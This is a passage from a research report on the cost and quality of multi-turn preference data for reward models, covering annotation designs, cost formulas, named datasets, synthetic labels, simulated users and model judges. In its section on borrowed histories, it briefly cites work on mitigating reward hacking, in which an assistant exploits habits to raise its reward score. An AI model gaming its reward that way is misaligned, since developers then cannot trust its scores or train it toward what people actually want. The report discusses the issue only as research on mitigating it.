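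In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy stayed high when the models received a verified summary of the current state instead of the full history. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that accuracy can drop within even a few turns. Spreading a task over several messages lowered it by an average of 36 points across eight models, and a further exchange that clarified something without changing the task lowered it by another 4. But GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on coding tasks in every multi-turn condition, so newer models can avoid much of this loss.

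These results give a reason for late comparisons that Anthropic's flat line doesn't refute. A comparison at turn 3 can't show an assistant forgetting something from 20 turns earlier. If a reward model's training data never included that mistake, the model may not penalise it, even if it judges ordinary replies well.

### Changing the depth of the training data

The most direct experiment would keep the number of human comparisons fixed, move some of them from early turns to late ones, train a reward model on each version of the dataset, and test each model at every turn. We found no such experiment, though a few are similar.

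Graf and colleagues varied the depth of the conversations used to train Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They added about 10,000 artificial conversations, cut to at most one, two, four or eight turns, to its usual preference data. In each pair, the preferred reply came from a stronger model than the rejected one, so no person had to choose between them. They trained the assistant with direct preference optimization, then had GPT-4.1 compare its replies in conversations of up to eight turns with replies to the same requests made without the earlier conversation.

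| Longest added conversation | Win rate against its own single-turn replies | Win rate against GPT-4's single-turn replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | 35.0% | 37.4% |
| 1 turn | 38.9% | 38.6% |
| 2 turns | 41.6% | 38.1% |
| 4 turns | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| 8 turns | 40.9% | 38.7% |

In the middle column, 50% would mean that the assistant did as well in conversation as on a single message. More than half of the gain from two-turn conversations also appeared with one-turn versions, which means much of the benefit came from having more chat data. The second turn seems to have helped a little more, but further turns brought no clear gain. Doubling the number of conversations to 20,000 helped more, raising the two win rates to 44.2% and 43.4%.

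These figures come from single runs, so gaps of a point or two may be noise. The test also favoured shallow data, because every request made sense without the earlier turns and an assistant could forget the whole conversation and still do well. The experiment suggests that a little history helps a lot when requests are self-contained. It can't show how much data from later turns an assistant needs to keep track of instructions, and it didn't involve a reward model.

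In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on about 73,000 pairs, nearly all of them single-turn or different only in the final reply. They trained another on the same data plus 31,000 pairs of artificial conversations that differed over several turns. In the worse conversation of each added pair, the assistant answered a slightly different request from the one the user had made. The researchers then used each reward model to choose the best of two, four or eight replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the conversations guided by the model with the extra data to be better, and that model's lead generally grew with the number of replies to choose from.

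The extra pairs clearly helped, but the reason is uncertain. Both models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, so the original model made more than two passes through its data, while the other made about one and a half passes through a more varied set. The extra data also raised reasoning accuracy on a mostly single-turn test from 78.6% to 82.5%, which suggests a general benefit as well as one specific to conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote the added conversations and judged the results, so the results may be biased towards its own standard for a good conversation.

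In two experiments outside preference data, single-turn training transferred well to multi-turn tasks. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compares models trained on equal amounts of tool-use data, either all single-turn or all multi-turn. Training on multi-turn examples made multi-turn performance worse, perhaps because errors built up within each example, while training on single-turn examples left it largely unchanged. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a small model reached similar accuracy over eight turns whether it had trained on one turn or several. Both results fit the idea that a reward model can learn most of what it needs from early turns. But these tasks have correct answers, whereas a good reply in conversation often depends on what a particular user has already said.

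### Running the missing test

A developer with enough data can test this directly.

1. Set aside whole trees for testing, ideally from people who contribute nothing to training. Splitting a single-path conversation would leak answers, because the winner of a test comparison at turn 2 would appear in the history of a training comparison at turn 3.
2. Choose a training size small enough that early comparisons alone could fill it.
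3. Train one reward model with all the available late comparisons, one with half of them and one with none, replacing those removed with early comparisons so that the total stays the same.
4. Test all three on the same late comparisons, and repeat the process with different random selections.

If removing half the late comparisons from the training data lowers accuracy at late turns, collecting more of them would probably help. If removing all of them barely changes accuracy, the reward model is learning what this test measures from the early turns. The test comparisons should include long-range mistakes, such as forgotten instructions, or the result will cover only the easier part of the problem.

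Using the same test comparisons for every model also narrows the margin, because two versions of a reward model tend to get the same comparisons right. Miller shows how to take advantage of this. With 400 test comparisons and two models at about 65% accuracy, the margin on the difference between them would be 6.6 points if each had its own test set. On a shared set, it is 4.7 points if the correlation between their results is 0.5, and 3.0 points if it is 0.8. With only 100 shared comparisons and a correlation of 0.8, the margin is still 6 points. A collector who wants an answer for turn 8 should therefore plan for several hundred test comparisons at that turn before the first conversation begins.

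## Comparing the cost with labelling only the last turn

To get 400 test comparisons at turn 8 from new conversations, a developer would have to start about 4,900 of them if 70% continue after each turn. Labelling only the last turn is far cheaper for late comparisons, because the developer starts with conversations that already have eight turns and needs only the last judgment. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the developer wants comparisons at every turn, hires several people to judge each pair, or has no suitable conversations to start from.

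### From a chat log to a comparison

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Take a conversation from a chat log and cut it just after one of the user's messages, discarding everything that follows.
2. Throw out conversations that contain personal information, unsafe requests or anything the annotators aren't qualified to judge.
3. Have two models each write a new reply to the last remaining message.
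4. Ask one or more newcomers to read the history and choose the better reply.
5. Merge their judgments and drop the pairs without a clear winner.

The collector sets the depth by choosing where to cut each conversation. Fewer logged conversations also reach the later turns, but the collector doesn't pay for the ones that ended early. In a log of a million conversations where 70% survive from each turn to the next, about 82,000 would reach turn 8.

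Cutting the conversation also gives both replies the same history. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) compared several ways of evaluating chatbots but left out reply-by-reply comparisons, because people's real conversations with different chatbots never have identical histories.

### NVIDIA's datasets

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is a large and well-documented example. Wang and colleagues took its coding and multilingual conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and the rest from WildChat, a log of about a million conversations. They wanted no text from ChatGPT, so they had a pool of 17 other models rewrite the earlier assistant replies. Two different models from that pool then wrote the final pair of replies. Histories could be up to 2,000 words long.

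Annotators saw only the rewritten history. They scored their preference from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie, or marked both replies as invalid. The filter for large disagreements removed a pair if its three closest scores were more than two points apart. The final label is the rounded average of those three scores, so a pair is a tie if the average rounds to zero.

In the same job, annotators also rated each reply on five qualities and wrote feedback on it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this feedback in *HelpSteer3* to train models that criticise and edit replies. The feedback averaged 438 characters per reply, and the reason for the preference averaged another 215. For a pair of replies, that is about 180 words, or four and a half minutes of typing at 40 words a minute. A collector who needs only comparisons can skip most of this work.

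The number of multi-turn conversations among the 40,476 is harder to determine. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the dataset's download page, describes "many" of them as multi-turn. The histories average 3.5 turns with a standard deviation of 4.1, and the averages range from 3.2 for general topics to 4.0 for the multilingual part. These figures imply that at least about 27% are multi-turn, because if fewer were, those conversations would have to be so long to keep the overall average at 3.5 that the standard deviation would exceed 4.1.

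The previous version of the dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), provides a better guess. About 29% of its samples were multi-turn and the overall average was 2.83 turns, so the multi-turn samples averaged about 7.3 turns. If the multi-turn samples in HelpSteer3-Preference are equally long, they make up about 40% of the dataset, or 16,000 pairs.

"Turns" here probably means messages from both sides, as it does for Finch and colleagues. An average of 3.5 messages would put the judged reply at turn 2.25 by this report's definition. NVIDIA has not published the number of pairs at each depth, but anyone with the files can count them from the list of earlier messages stored with each pair.

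The average number of turns can't replace that count. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) makes this point about safety datasets that combine text and images, and reports the full distribution for its own. Among the datasets it covers, SafeMT averages 4.0 turns, with 20% of its dialogues reaching seven or more, while every dialogue in MTMCS-Bench has exactly three.

| Dataset | Pairs | Length of conversations | Judgments per pair | Removed |
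| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 29% multi-turn, average 2.8 | 3.41 on average | about 10% of samples, for disagreement |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 | as above | 3 to 5 | 10% for disagreement, then 22% as ties |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476, including ties | average 3.5 | 3 to 5 | "neither valid" and wide disagreement |
| PERSONAJUDGE | 700 in each of two sets | 3 to 5 turns | 3 | empty or garbled replies, before labelling |

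The 7,118 pairs come from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which published preferences collected alongside HelpSteer2's ratings. Its data give the clearest figure for the usable share, about 70%, which is what remains after removing 10% of pairs and then 22% of the rest.

### The cost of one usable comparison

Let $w$ be the time to write a user message, $p$ the time to read and place one reply, and $h$ the time to read one earlier exchange. If $a$ newcomers judge each pair and a share $q$ of pairs is usable, a comparison of two replies at turn $t$ costs

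$$\text{newcomer cost} = \frac{a\,[\,2p + h(t-1)\,]}{q}$$

In a live single-path design, one worker writes each user message and compares the two replies to it, which takes $w + 2p$ per turn. Suppose a share $s$ of conversations continues after each turn, and only comparisons at turn $t$ are of any use. Each then costs

$$\text{live cost} = \frac{(w + 2p)(1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^{t-1})}{q\,s^{t-1}}$$

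The top line is the average time spent up to turn $t$ on each conversation that starts. The bottom line is the share of conversations that reach turn $t$ and yield a usable comparison there.

The assumed times are 60 seconds for $w$, 45 for $p$ and 30 for $h$. The table uses one judge per pair and counts every comparison as usable. Live workers write their own opening messages, so turn 1 takes them 60 seconds longer than it would with a ready-made message.

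| Turn | Newcomer | Live worker, this turn alone | Live worker, all turns up to this one | The same, with 70% survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 s | 150 s | 150 s | 150 s |
| 2 | 120 s | 150 s | 300 s | 364 s |
| 3 | 150 s | 150 s | 450 s | 670 s |
| 4 | 180 s | 150 s | 600 s | 1,108 s |
| 6 | 240 s | 150 s | 900 s | 2,625 s |
| 8 | 300 s | 150 s | 1,200 s | 5,721 s |

The first two columns of times meet at turn 3. From turn 4 onwards, writing another message takes a live worker less time than a newcomer needs to catch up. Both people read the two replies, so that part cancels, and the costs are equal when $w = h(t-1)$, or

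$$t = 1 + \frac{w}{h}$$

For a collector who wants comparisons at every turn, the relevant measure is total time. Newcomers are faster at turns 1 and 2, so their total stays below a live worker's for longer than their time per turn does. Separate newcomers take 540 seconds to judge a four-turn conversation, compared with 600 for a live worker. The totals are equal at five turns, and live work is faster from six. If only 70% of conversations survive each turn, most comparisons come from early turns, and the live design takes less time than newcomers judging the same mix of turns only if conversations can run to ten turns or more.

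One newcomer could also judge every turn of a logged conversation, comparing two fresh replies at each turn and then reading on. Four turns would take 450 seconds, less than either of the other methods. This is faster than live work at any length, as long as reading an exchange takes less time than writing a message. But all four judgments come from one person and one conversation, as they do in live work. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the design effect is 1.3 and the four judgments are worth about three independent comparisons.

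The gap is much wider for turn 4 alone. A newcomer takes 180 seconds, while a live worker takes 600, or about 1,108 with 70% survival. Part of the live worker's time is avoidable, since a worker who is only there to reach turn 4 doesn't need to compare replies at earlier turns. If each earlier turn has one reply that takes 35 seconds to read, the live worker's time falls to 435 seconds, or about 757 with 70% survival.

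A fair estimate should also give credit for the earlier comparisons if a developer can use them. With 70% survival, each comparison at turn 4 comes with an average of 2.9 at turn 1, 2.0 at turn 2 and 1.4 at turn 3. Newcomers would take 722 seconds to provide those earlier comparisons. Subtracting that from 1,108 seconds leaves 386 for the comparison at turn 4, still more than twice the 180 seconds a newcomer would take.

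### When the ranking flips

If 70% of pairs are usable in both designs, the time per usable pair at turn 4 rises to 257 seconds for a newcomer and 857 seconds for a live worker, or 1,582 with dropouts, but the ratios stay the same. If the usable shares differ, final-turn collection still takes less time at turn 4 unless its share is less than 30% of the live design's, or 16% with dropouts. At turn 3, the two designs take the same time per turn, so even a small difference in usable shares would determine which is faster for a collector who wants every turn.

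Other assumptions have more effect. Each row of the next table changes one of them.

| Change | Newcomers, turn 4 | Live worker, turn 4 only | Turn at which one more comparison costs the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (70% survival) | 180 s | 1,108 s | 3 |
| Every conversation continues | 180 s | 600 s | 3 |
| Writing a message takes 30 s | 180 s | 886 s | 2 |
| Writing a message takes 120 s | 180 s | 1,551 s | 5 |
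| Reading an exchange takes 60 s | 270 s | 1,108 s | 2 |
| Three newcomers judge each pair | 540 s | 1,108 s | none, live is always cheaper |

Sixty seconds is a realistic time for reading one exchange. An average "turn" in HelpSteer3-Preference's histories takes about 30 seconds to read, so an exchange takes about a minute if a turn is a single message. On average, an annotator had about 110 seconds of history and 140 seconds of replies to read.

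The comparison depends most on the number of judges per pair. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 annotators per pair, because Wang and colleagues added two more when the first three disagreed strongly. At that rate, labelling a pair at turn 4 takes 614 seconds, slightly more than one live worker needs to complete four turns without dropouts. The live worker also provides three earlier comparisons, but each of the four rests on one person's opinion. If both designs used three labels per pair, two newcomers would have to join the live worker at turn 4, and the live design would take 960 seconds, compared with 540 for three newcomers.

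Quality control can further increase the number of annotations needed. The HelpSteer2 researchers and their labelling contractor discarded about half of all the annotations collected, removing outliers and the work of unreliable annotators. Three annotations remained for each of the 10,681 pairs, which suggests that the project collected around six per pair. Only 7,118 pairs had a clear preference, so each of those took about nine annotations. A live project with the same standards would also discard many annotations, so these figures are better evidence of how much work careful labelling takes than of an advantage for live projects.

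These calculations also treat the logged conversation as free. If a collector has to pay someone to have it, writing four messages and reading three replies takes 345 seconds, and a newcomer's judgment brings the total to 525 seconds. If the writer judged the last pair instead, the total would be 435 seconds. Paying for new conversations and having newcomers judge them therefore makes sense only if a second opinion is worth the extra 90 seconds of paid work, or if the collector can reuse the history with replies from other models.

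At late turns, annotators new to a conversation should usually rank more than two replies, because they read the history only once however many they rank. At turn 4, ranking two replies takes 180 seconds, three takes 225 and four takes 270. By the earlier measure of a ranking's worth, the time per separate comparison falls from 180 seconds with two replies to 97 with three and 71 with four. HelpSteer2 instead reduced the number of replies from four in its predecessor to two, to make the task less demanding.

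Two replies also leave no choice about which pair to use. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) trained reward models using patterns in human visual attention, and its method improved results least on HelpSteer2. The researchers suspect this is because they could pair the best and worst replies in other datasets, while HelpSteer2 offered only one pair, often close in quality. This explanation is a guess, because the datasets differ in many other ways. OpenAssistant's data averaged 2.82 replies per prompt after the researchers processed it. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and worst replies is 50% larger with three replies than with two, and using three takes 25% more time at turn 4.

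### Measured times from 2022

Finch and colleagues report how long it took both to hold conversations and to judge them, which few studies do. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging 30.3 messages each, about 15 of them chatbot replies. Paid workers who had not taken part then evaluated the conversations in several ways.

| Task | Median time | Time per chatbot reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
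| Holding the conversation | 8.08 min | 32 s |
| Rating the whole conversation on eight qualities | 2.81 min | 11 s |
| Comparing two whole conversations on eight qualities | 4.35 min | 9 s |
| Rating every reply on eight qualities | 19.94 min | 79 s |

At the study's rate of $20 an hour, rating every reply in a conversation cost about $6.65, compared with $2.69 for holding the conversation. The $6.65 covered eight qualities, which workers rated in separate tasks, so rating a single quality took only about two and a half minutes per conversation, or 10 seconds per reply.

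The times for these tasks help to check the crossover because they let us compare the time spent writing a message with the time spent reading an exchange. None of the tasks compared sibling replies, however. Three produced ratings or no judgment, and the fourth compared whole conversations with different histories. Workers who rated a whole conversation spent 11 seconds per exchange, including choosing their ratings, so reading took at most 11 seconds. Holding the conversation took 32 seconds per exchange, which leaves at least 21 for writing and waiting. Dividing 21 by 11 gives 1.9, which is close to the assumed ratio of 2 and puts the crossover just before turn 3.

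If the workers spent a minute choosing ratings, the crossover moves to between turns 4 and 5. It could also be earlier, since the conversation time may include the time students spent giving ratings afterwards. The chats were casual, with user messages averaging about 11 tokens, and all the times are roughly a third of the assumed ones. Long technical requests would take longer to write, but their answers would also take longer to read.

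### What the price leaves out

A logged conversation can stop making sense once another model has rewritten half of it. In one coding example on NVIDIA's download page, the user's last message is a request to change a symbol in a line that begins "tasks_B =". The user was referring to code that ChatGPT had written in the original conversation, and the rewritten one has no such line. One reply made the equivalent change in the program that was there, and the other just repeated the user's line with the new symbol. All three annotators preferred the first reply by the same margin, and none of them mentioned in their written reasons that the line was missing.

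The comparison is still sensible, because the better reply handled a confusing request well. NVIDIA told annotators to judge how well a reply handled the situation even if the start of the conversation was nonsense. Wang and colleagues inspected about a hundred rewritten conversations before labelling began and found such problems rare. They add that a few odd histories might make models more robust to ambiguous requests and user mistakes. The risk of an incoherent history should grow with depth, though, because each extra exchange adds another reply that the user never saw.

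Keeping the original replies avoids this mismatch, but then the histories reflect whichever assistant produced the log. The logs behind HelpSteer3-Preference end in April 2023 and April 2024, so they contain requests that people made of much weaker assistants. Live workers can instead talk to the model a developer is training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a method that learns penalties for the habits an assistant exploits to raise its score. Multi-turn and single-turn training led to similar penalties, even though the single-turn version used histories from a dataset, which is some reassurance about borrowing histories. But the experiments covered only such habits, so they don't show whether borrowed histories teach a reward model to notice a forgotten instruction.

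Newcomers may also skim. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, researchers limited conversations to three to five turns so that evaluators could follow them without too much effort. Under the assumed times, judgments at those turns would take 150 to 210 seconds, but the median was under 50. Someone reading four words a second would get through about 190 words in that time. The conversations may have been short, or the evaluators may have gone straight to the last two replies. A collector can check for skimming by planting pairs in which one reply contradicts something from the first turn, because anyone who reads only the end of the conversation will do no better than chance on them.

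Even attentive newcomers can disagree about how much the history should count. HelpSteer2's annotators initially had an agreement of only 0.17 on coherence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had to clarify, among other things, whether coherence included consistency with earlier turns. Agreement eventually rose to 0.43, still far below the 0.79 for helpfulness, though nearly all replies were coherent, which makes high agreement on this scale harder to reach. In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), three outside workers rated each reply in 119 conversations averaging eight turns, and their agreement on a similar scale was only 0.31.

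High agreement in a finished dataset is weak evidence that its annotators originally agreed. For HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement was 0.49 in the raw data. It rose to 0.84 after Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgments and disputed pairs, and to 0.88 after they removed ties. Some of the discarded judgments were careless, but others probably reflected real differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) studied such disagreements in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs, instead of discarding them. A collector needs to keep the individual votes to measure how often people disagree at late turns.

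Live workers know what they wanted from the conversation, including things they never wrote down, but they may favour a reply that flatters them. Finch and colleagues' results suggest that outsiders miss some of what participants care about. The researchers used outsiders' judgments to predict how participants had rated their own conversations, or which of two they had preferred. The outsiders' comparisons were generally worse predictors than the outsiders' ratings or labels for specific behaviours. The outsiders made fewer than 200 comparisons, all of entire conversations, so the gap may be smaller for a single reply.

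A developer with live data can measure this directly by having newcomers judge a few hundred of the same pairs, spread across turns, without seeing the original choices. If two newcomers judge each pair, the developer can also see how often newcomers agree with each other. If they agree at late turns but often differ from the live worker, they are probably missing something the worker knew, or the worker has a bias they don't share.

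## Handing part of the work to models

Collecting final-turn pairs is cheap because the conversations already exist. A collector without suitable logs can have a language model play the user and can also have a model choose the better reply. A model's label costs a cent or two, while a person's costs from ten cents to several dollars. But simulated users behave differently from real ones, and most of the evidence for model labels comes from short conversations.

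### Writing becomes almost free

Most collectors already use models to write sibling replies. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) also had a small model write the user's messages. It produced 214,528 conversations of one to three turns, each ending with two replies to the last message, for $15.56. A model that cost 100 times as much per token could write each conversation for under a cent.

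The saving in human labour depends on which turns the collector wants. Under the assumed times, a full tree with three replies per message and four turns takes 180 minutes if a different person handles each node. Writing the follow-ups takes only 39 of those minutes, so using a simulated user to write them cuts human time by 22%. If the collector wants only turn 4, and with 70% survival, a simulated user cuts the human time per comparison from 1,108 seconds to the 180 that a newcomer needs to judge the finished conversation.

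Judging then becomes the bottleneck. A model could add a fifth turn to the full tree in minutes, but people would need about eight hours to read and rank everything in it.

### InterMT's deep trees

*InterMT*, the dataset of conversations that mix text and images, shows this on a large scale. Its agents, which were language models with tools for finding and editing images, began with 15,604 seed questions. In each round, they played the user, wrote 10 possible follow-ups and kept one to three. They then generated at least 10 replies to each follow-up and usually kept two to four.

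With two follow-ups and three replies, every path splits into six in each round, so five rounds would produce $6^5$ = 7,776 paths from one question. The researchers kept far fewer, generating at least eight conversations per question, or about 125,000 in total. They then removed those with irrelevant images or follow-ups that strayed too far, which left 52,600. About 22,000 of these (41.92%) had five or more turns.

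People judged them only after that. Thirty full-time annotators scored individual turns on four qualities, such as consistency with the earlier conversation, and whole conversations on five more. A second team checked their work, and the researchers audited 20% of it.

The result was 32,459 annotations of turns and whole conversations. The long conversations alone contain at least 110,000 turns, counting a shared turn once for each conversation it appears in. Most of the deep turns therefore probably have no human comparison of their own, but they can still provide histories for later labelling.

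The annotators earned $8.56 to $10.23 an hour. At those rates, a simple comparison at turn 4 would cost 43 to 51 cents under the assumed times, and scoring several qualities would cost more.

*InterMT* also gives some evidence on whether the unlabelled turns matter. The researchers trained judge models on the first few turns and tested them on later ones. Training on more turns improved the predictions, but the benefit shrank as the tested turns got further from the training turns. This is less encouraging than the flat accuracy in Anthropic's data, and suggests that early labels can't fully replace late ones.

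### The price of a label

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference sample costs $1.30 to $1.55. They based this on an earlier Anthropic project in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies, dividing the reported spending on workers, at least $60,000, by roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The result roughly estimates the cost of commissioning similar data, excluding management and software. If each sample was a whole conversation that contained several judgments, the price per comparison would be lower.

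The same price may be too low for more careful work. HelpSteer3-Preference used at least three annotators per pair, each with about 250 seconds of reading. If $1.30 covered all three, each would earn only about $6 an hour.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and each judgment took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Its annotators judged ready-made pairs, while the workers in the Anthropic project also had to hold the conversations, which probably explains part of the difference.

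For the synthetic labels, Banerjee and colleagues had a model with 32 billion parameters vote 32 times on each pair, with the replies in random order. Judging accounted for almost 99% of the total cost.

| Label | Price per pair | What the price covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human, Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30–$1.55 | Workers' pay in the earlier project |
| Human, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–$0.70 | Judging a ready-made pair |
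| Model, chat | $0.0102 | Writing one to three turns, then 32 votes |
| Model, summaries | $0.0194 | Writing a post and two summaries, then 32 votes |

Model labels also get more expensive with depth, because the judge has to process the history for every vote. An eight-turn conversation can be 4,700 tokens long, and 32 votes on it would cost about 5 cents at the token prices in the study. A person new to the conversation needs 300 seconds at turn 8, which costs between $2.33 and $7.50 at Community Alignment's pay rates.

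### What each budget bought

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or synthetic data costing the same amount. A separate model then compared the trained models' replies with the preferred replies in existing human datasets. The table shows how many pairs each budget bought for the chat task.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
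| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

On chat, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Results then levelled off for two of the three models, while Olmo 3's win rate fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000. Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained level up to $1,000, but at $13,000 two of the three beat the best result from synthetic data.

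On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama 3.1 reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen 2.5's win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 human pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

The test may have favoured the synthetic chat data, because the researchers modelled that data on the same Anthropic conversations that supplied the test questions. This can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's own human data did worse than HelpSteer3. A bigger concern is that the judge was also a model, and it may prefer the same kinds of replies as the model that labelled the training data. Two of the researchers checked 50 chat comparisons and agreed with the judge on 72% and 76% of them, and with each other on 80%. That is reassuring, but with only 50 comparisons the margin of error is about 12 points.

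Whatever its size, the advantage applies to conversations of at most three turns. The study didn't test whether synthetic labels are still good value at turn 6.

### Using human labels to guide models

Across nearly every model and task, splitting the $13,000 between human and synthetic data gave worse results on average than using the better of the two sources alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* instead used human labels to guide the models' labelling.

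The team collected 40 million existing preference pairs, most of them containing text written by models. Annotators checked a small part, using search engines and language models where helpful. The team then trained a reward model on the data so far and looked for more pairs like the ones it still got wrong. Language models labelled each new pair using up to eight similar examples that people had labelled. After eight rounds, reward models and language models sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

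People fully verified only a small share of the pairs, fewer than 500,000 according to the team. The actual number may be much lower, because 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for nine months comes to about 80,000 to 120,000. After eight rounds, the method with human guidance averaged 83.0 on tests of reward models, compared with 74.5 for a version without it.

The team also measured how often different methods agreed with its verified labels.

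| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to unaided people, because the annotators who made the verified labels could use language models.

When two replies are about equally good, a label that is right with probability $a$ has $(2a-1)^2$ times the Fisher information of a perfect label. On subjective questions, that gives 0.07 for models alone and 0.27 for unaided people, so about four model labels would give as much information as one human label. At a cent each, the four would still cost far less.

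However, this works only if the models' mistakes are random. A judge that prefers long replies will prefer them in every pair, and more labels will strengthen that preference in the reward model. Asking the same judge again doesn't help much either, since in Banerjee and colleagues' chat data an average of 92% of the 32 votes on each pair agreed. Shared mistakes could explain why unguided labels stopped helping in both studies, although Banerjee and colleagues suspect that their conversations, all written by one small model, also lacked variety.

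For planning, *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests prices of 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a guided model label and 1 cent for automatically sorting a pair. Its example budget of $50,000 allots $25,000 to 50,000 human labels and $25,000 to 500,000 guided labels, which leaves nothing for the several million sorted pairs it also lists. Splitting the second $25,000 equally between guided labels and sorting would buy 250,000 guided labels and 1.25 million sorted pairs. None of these prices varies with depth, so a planner should raise them for late turns.

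### Simulated users in later turns

Models can follow a script well. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* inspected 2,317 simulated messages that had to convey particular information and found that 98.6% did so. A collector who wants to test whether an assistant remembers an instruction from turn 1 can therefore have a model give that instruction and continue the conversation.

Imitating a real person is harder. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 real conversations with at least four user messages and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote about 21 words per message, while the six simulators made by prompting ordinary assistants averaged between 60 and 300. Those six also gave more praise, revealed more about themselves and caused fewer misunderstandings than real users did.

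Real people often leave things out, then complain or correct the assistant at turn 3 or 4. These situations make late comparisons worth labelling, and they come up less often if a simulated user explains everything at the start and is pleased with every answer.

Long messages also make human judging slower. The wordiest simulator wrote 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. At four words a second, a newcomer would need almost nine minutes to read the user's side alone, instead of 38 seconds.

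Simulated users can make assistants look better than they are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators.

Asking a model to write more like a person doesn't solve the problem. *AutoSim* (2026) tried short instructions, repeated revision and real examples with a simulated search user, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

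Training a model on real users' messages works better. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator for covering its task and for fooling a detector trained on real conversations. About 46% of its conversations met their standards for both, compared with 14% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most natural of the ordinary assistants, passed the naturalness test only 10% of the time. Simulated conversations cost so little to write that the other 54% could be discarded. But the simulator was trained on conversations of at most five user messages, so its behaviour at turn 8 is uncertain.

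Some results are more favourable to simulators. *PersonaForge* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations averaging about six user messages. Annotators who didn't know which were which rated the simulated ones within a quarter of a point of the real ones on a five-point scale, though the study had only 16 conversations of each kind. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when testing assistants. But a simulator can be good enough for ranking assistants correctly and still produce poor material for training them.

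*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between 24 user simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators with different habits reduced these differences and is an inexpensive precaution.

Models can also drift from their assigned role as a conversation gets deeper. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted noticeably within eight rounds of talking to itself. That model is old, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer work in which several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations got longer.

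The other problem is that a realistic simulator, like a real user, will end some conversations before they reach the later turns. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained simulators to stop when a person would, for example after getting the information they wanted. If the collector forces such a simulator to continue to turn 8, it may write final turns that no real user would have written. Choosing tasks that need eight turns is safer than stretching three-turn tasks to that length.

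### Model judges in long conversations

A model judge may not detect these problems. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and a reference set of dialogues 0.772. The researchers attribute part of the gap to instructions that rewarded long conversations with many follow-ups. The scores were nearly equal on context and clarity, which depend less on length. A collector who prunes a tree with such a judge could end up keeping the longest and most agreeable branches.

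Model judges also favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this with eight models and medical conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. All 32 estimates showed a judge ranking its own conversation higher than outside judges did. The bias didn't grow consistently with length, so having a different model judge the replies should help as much at turn 8 as at turn 2.

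*InterMT* gives the most discouraging evidence on whether model judges agree with people about late replies. When five models chose between pairs that people had already judged, their average accuracy was 50% to 54% for single turns and 51% to 55% for whole conversations, barely better than guessing. On a separate measure, models agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations, while people agreed with one another more than 80% of the time. The paper advises against replacing human annotators.

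The models were from 2024 and 2025, and today's may do much better. The images don't explain all of the difficulty, since accuracy was just as low for text quality. The task may also have been hard because the agents had already discarded the weakest replies, which left pairs that were closer in quality.

In a small check in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), however, one researcher compared replies in multi-turn conversations and agreed with the model judge in 74 of 80 cases. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could be from about 85% to 97%, and one person's choices are weak evidence of how other people would choose.

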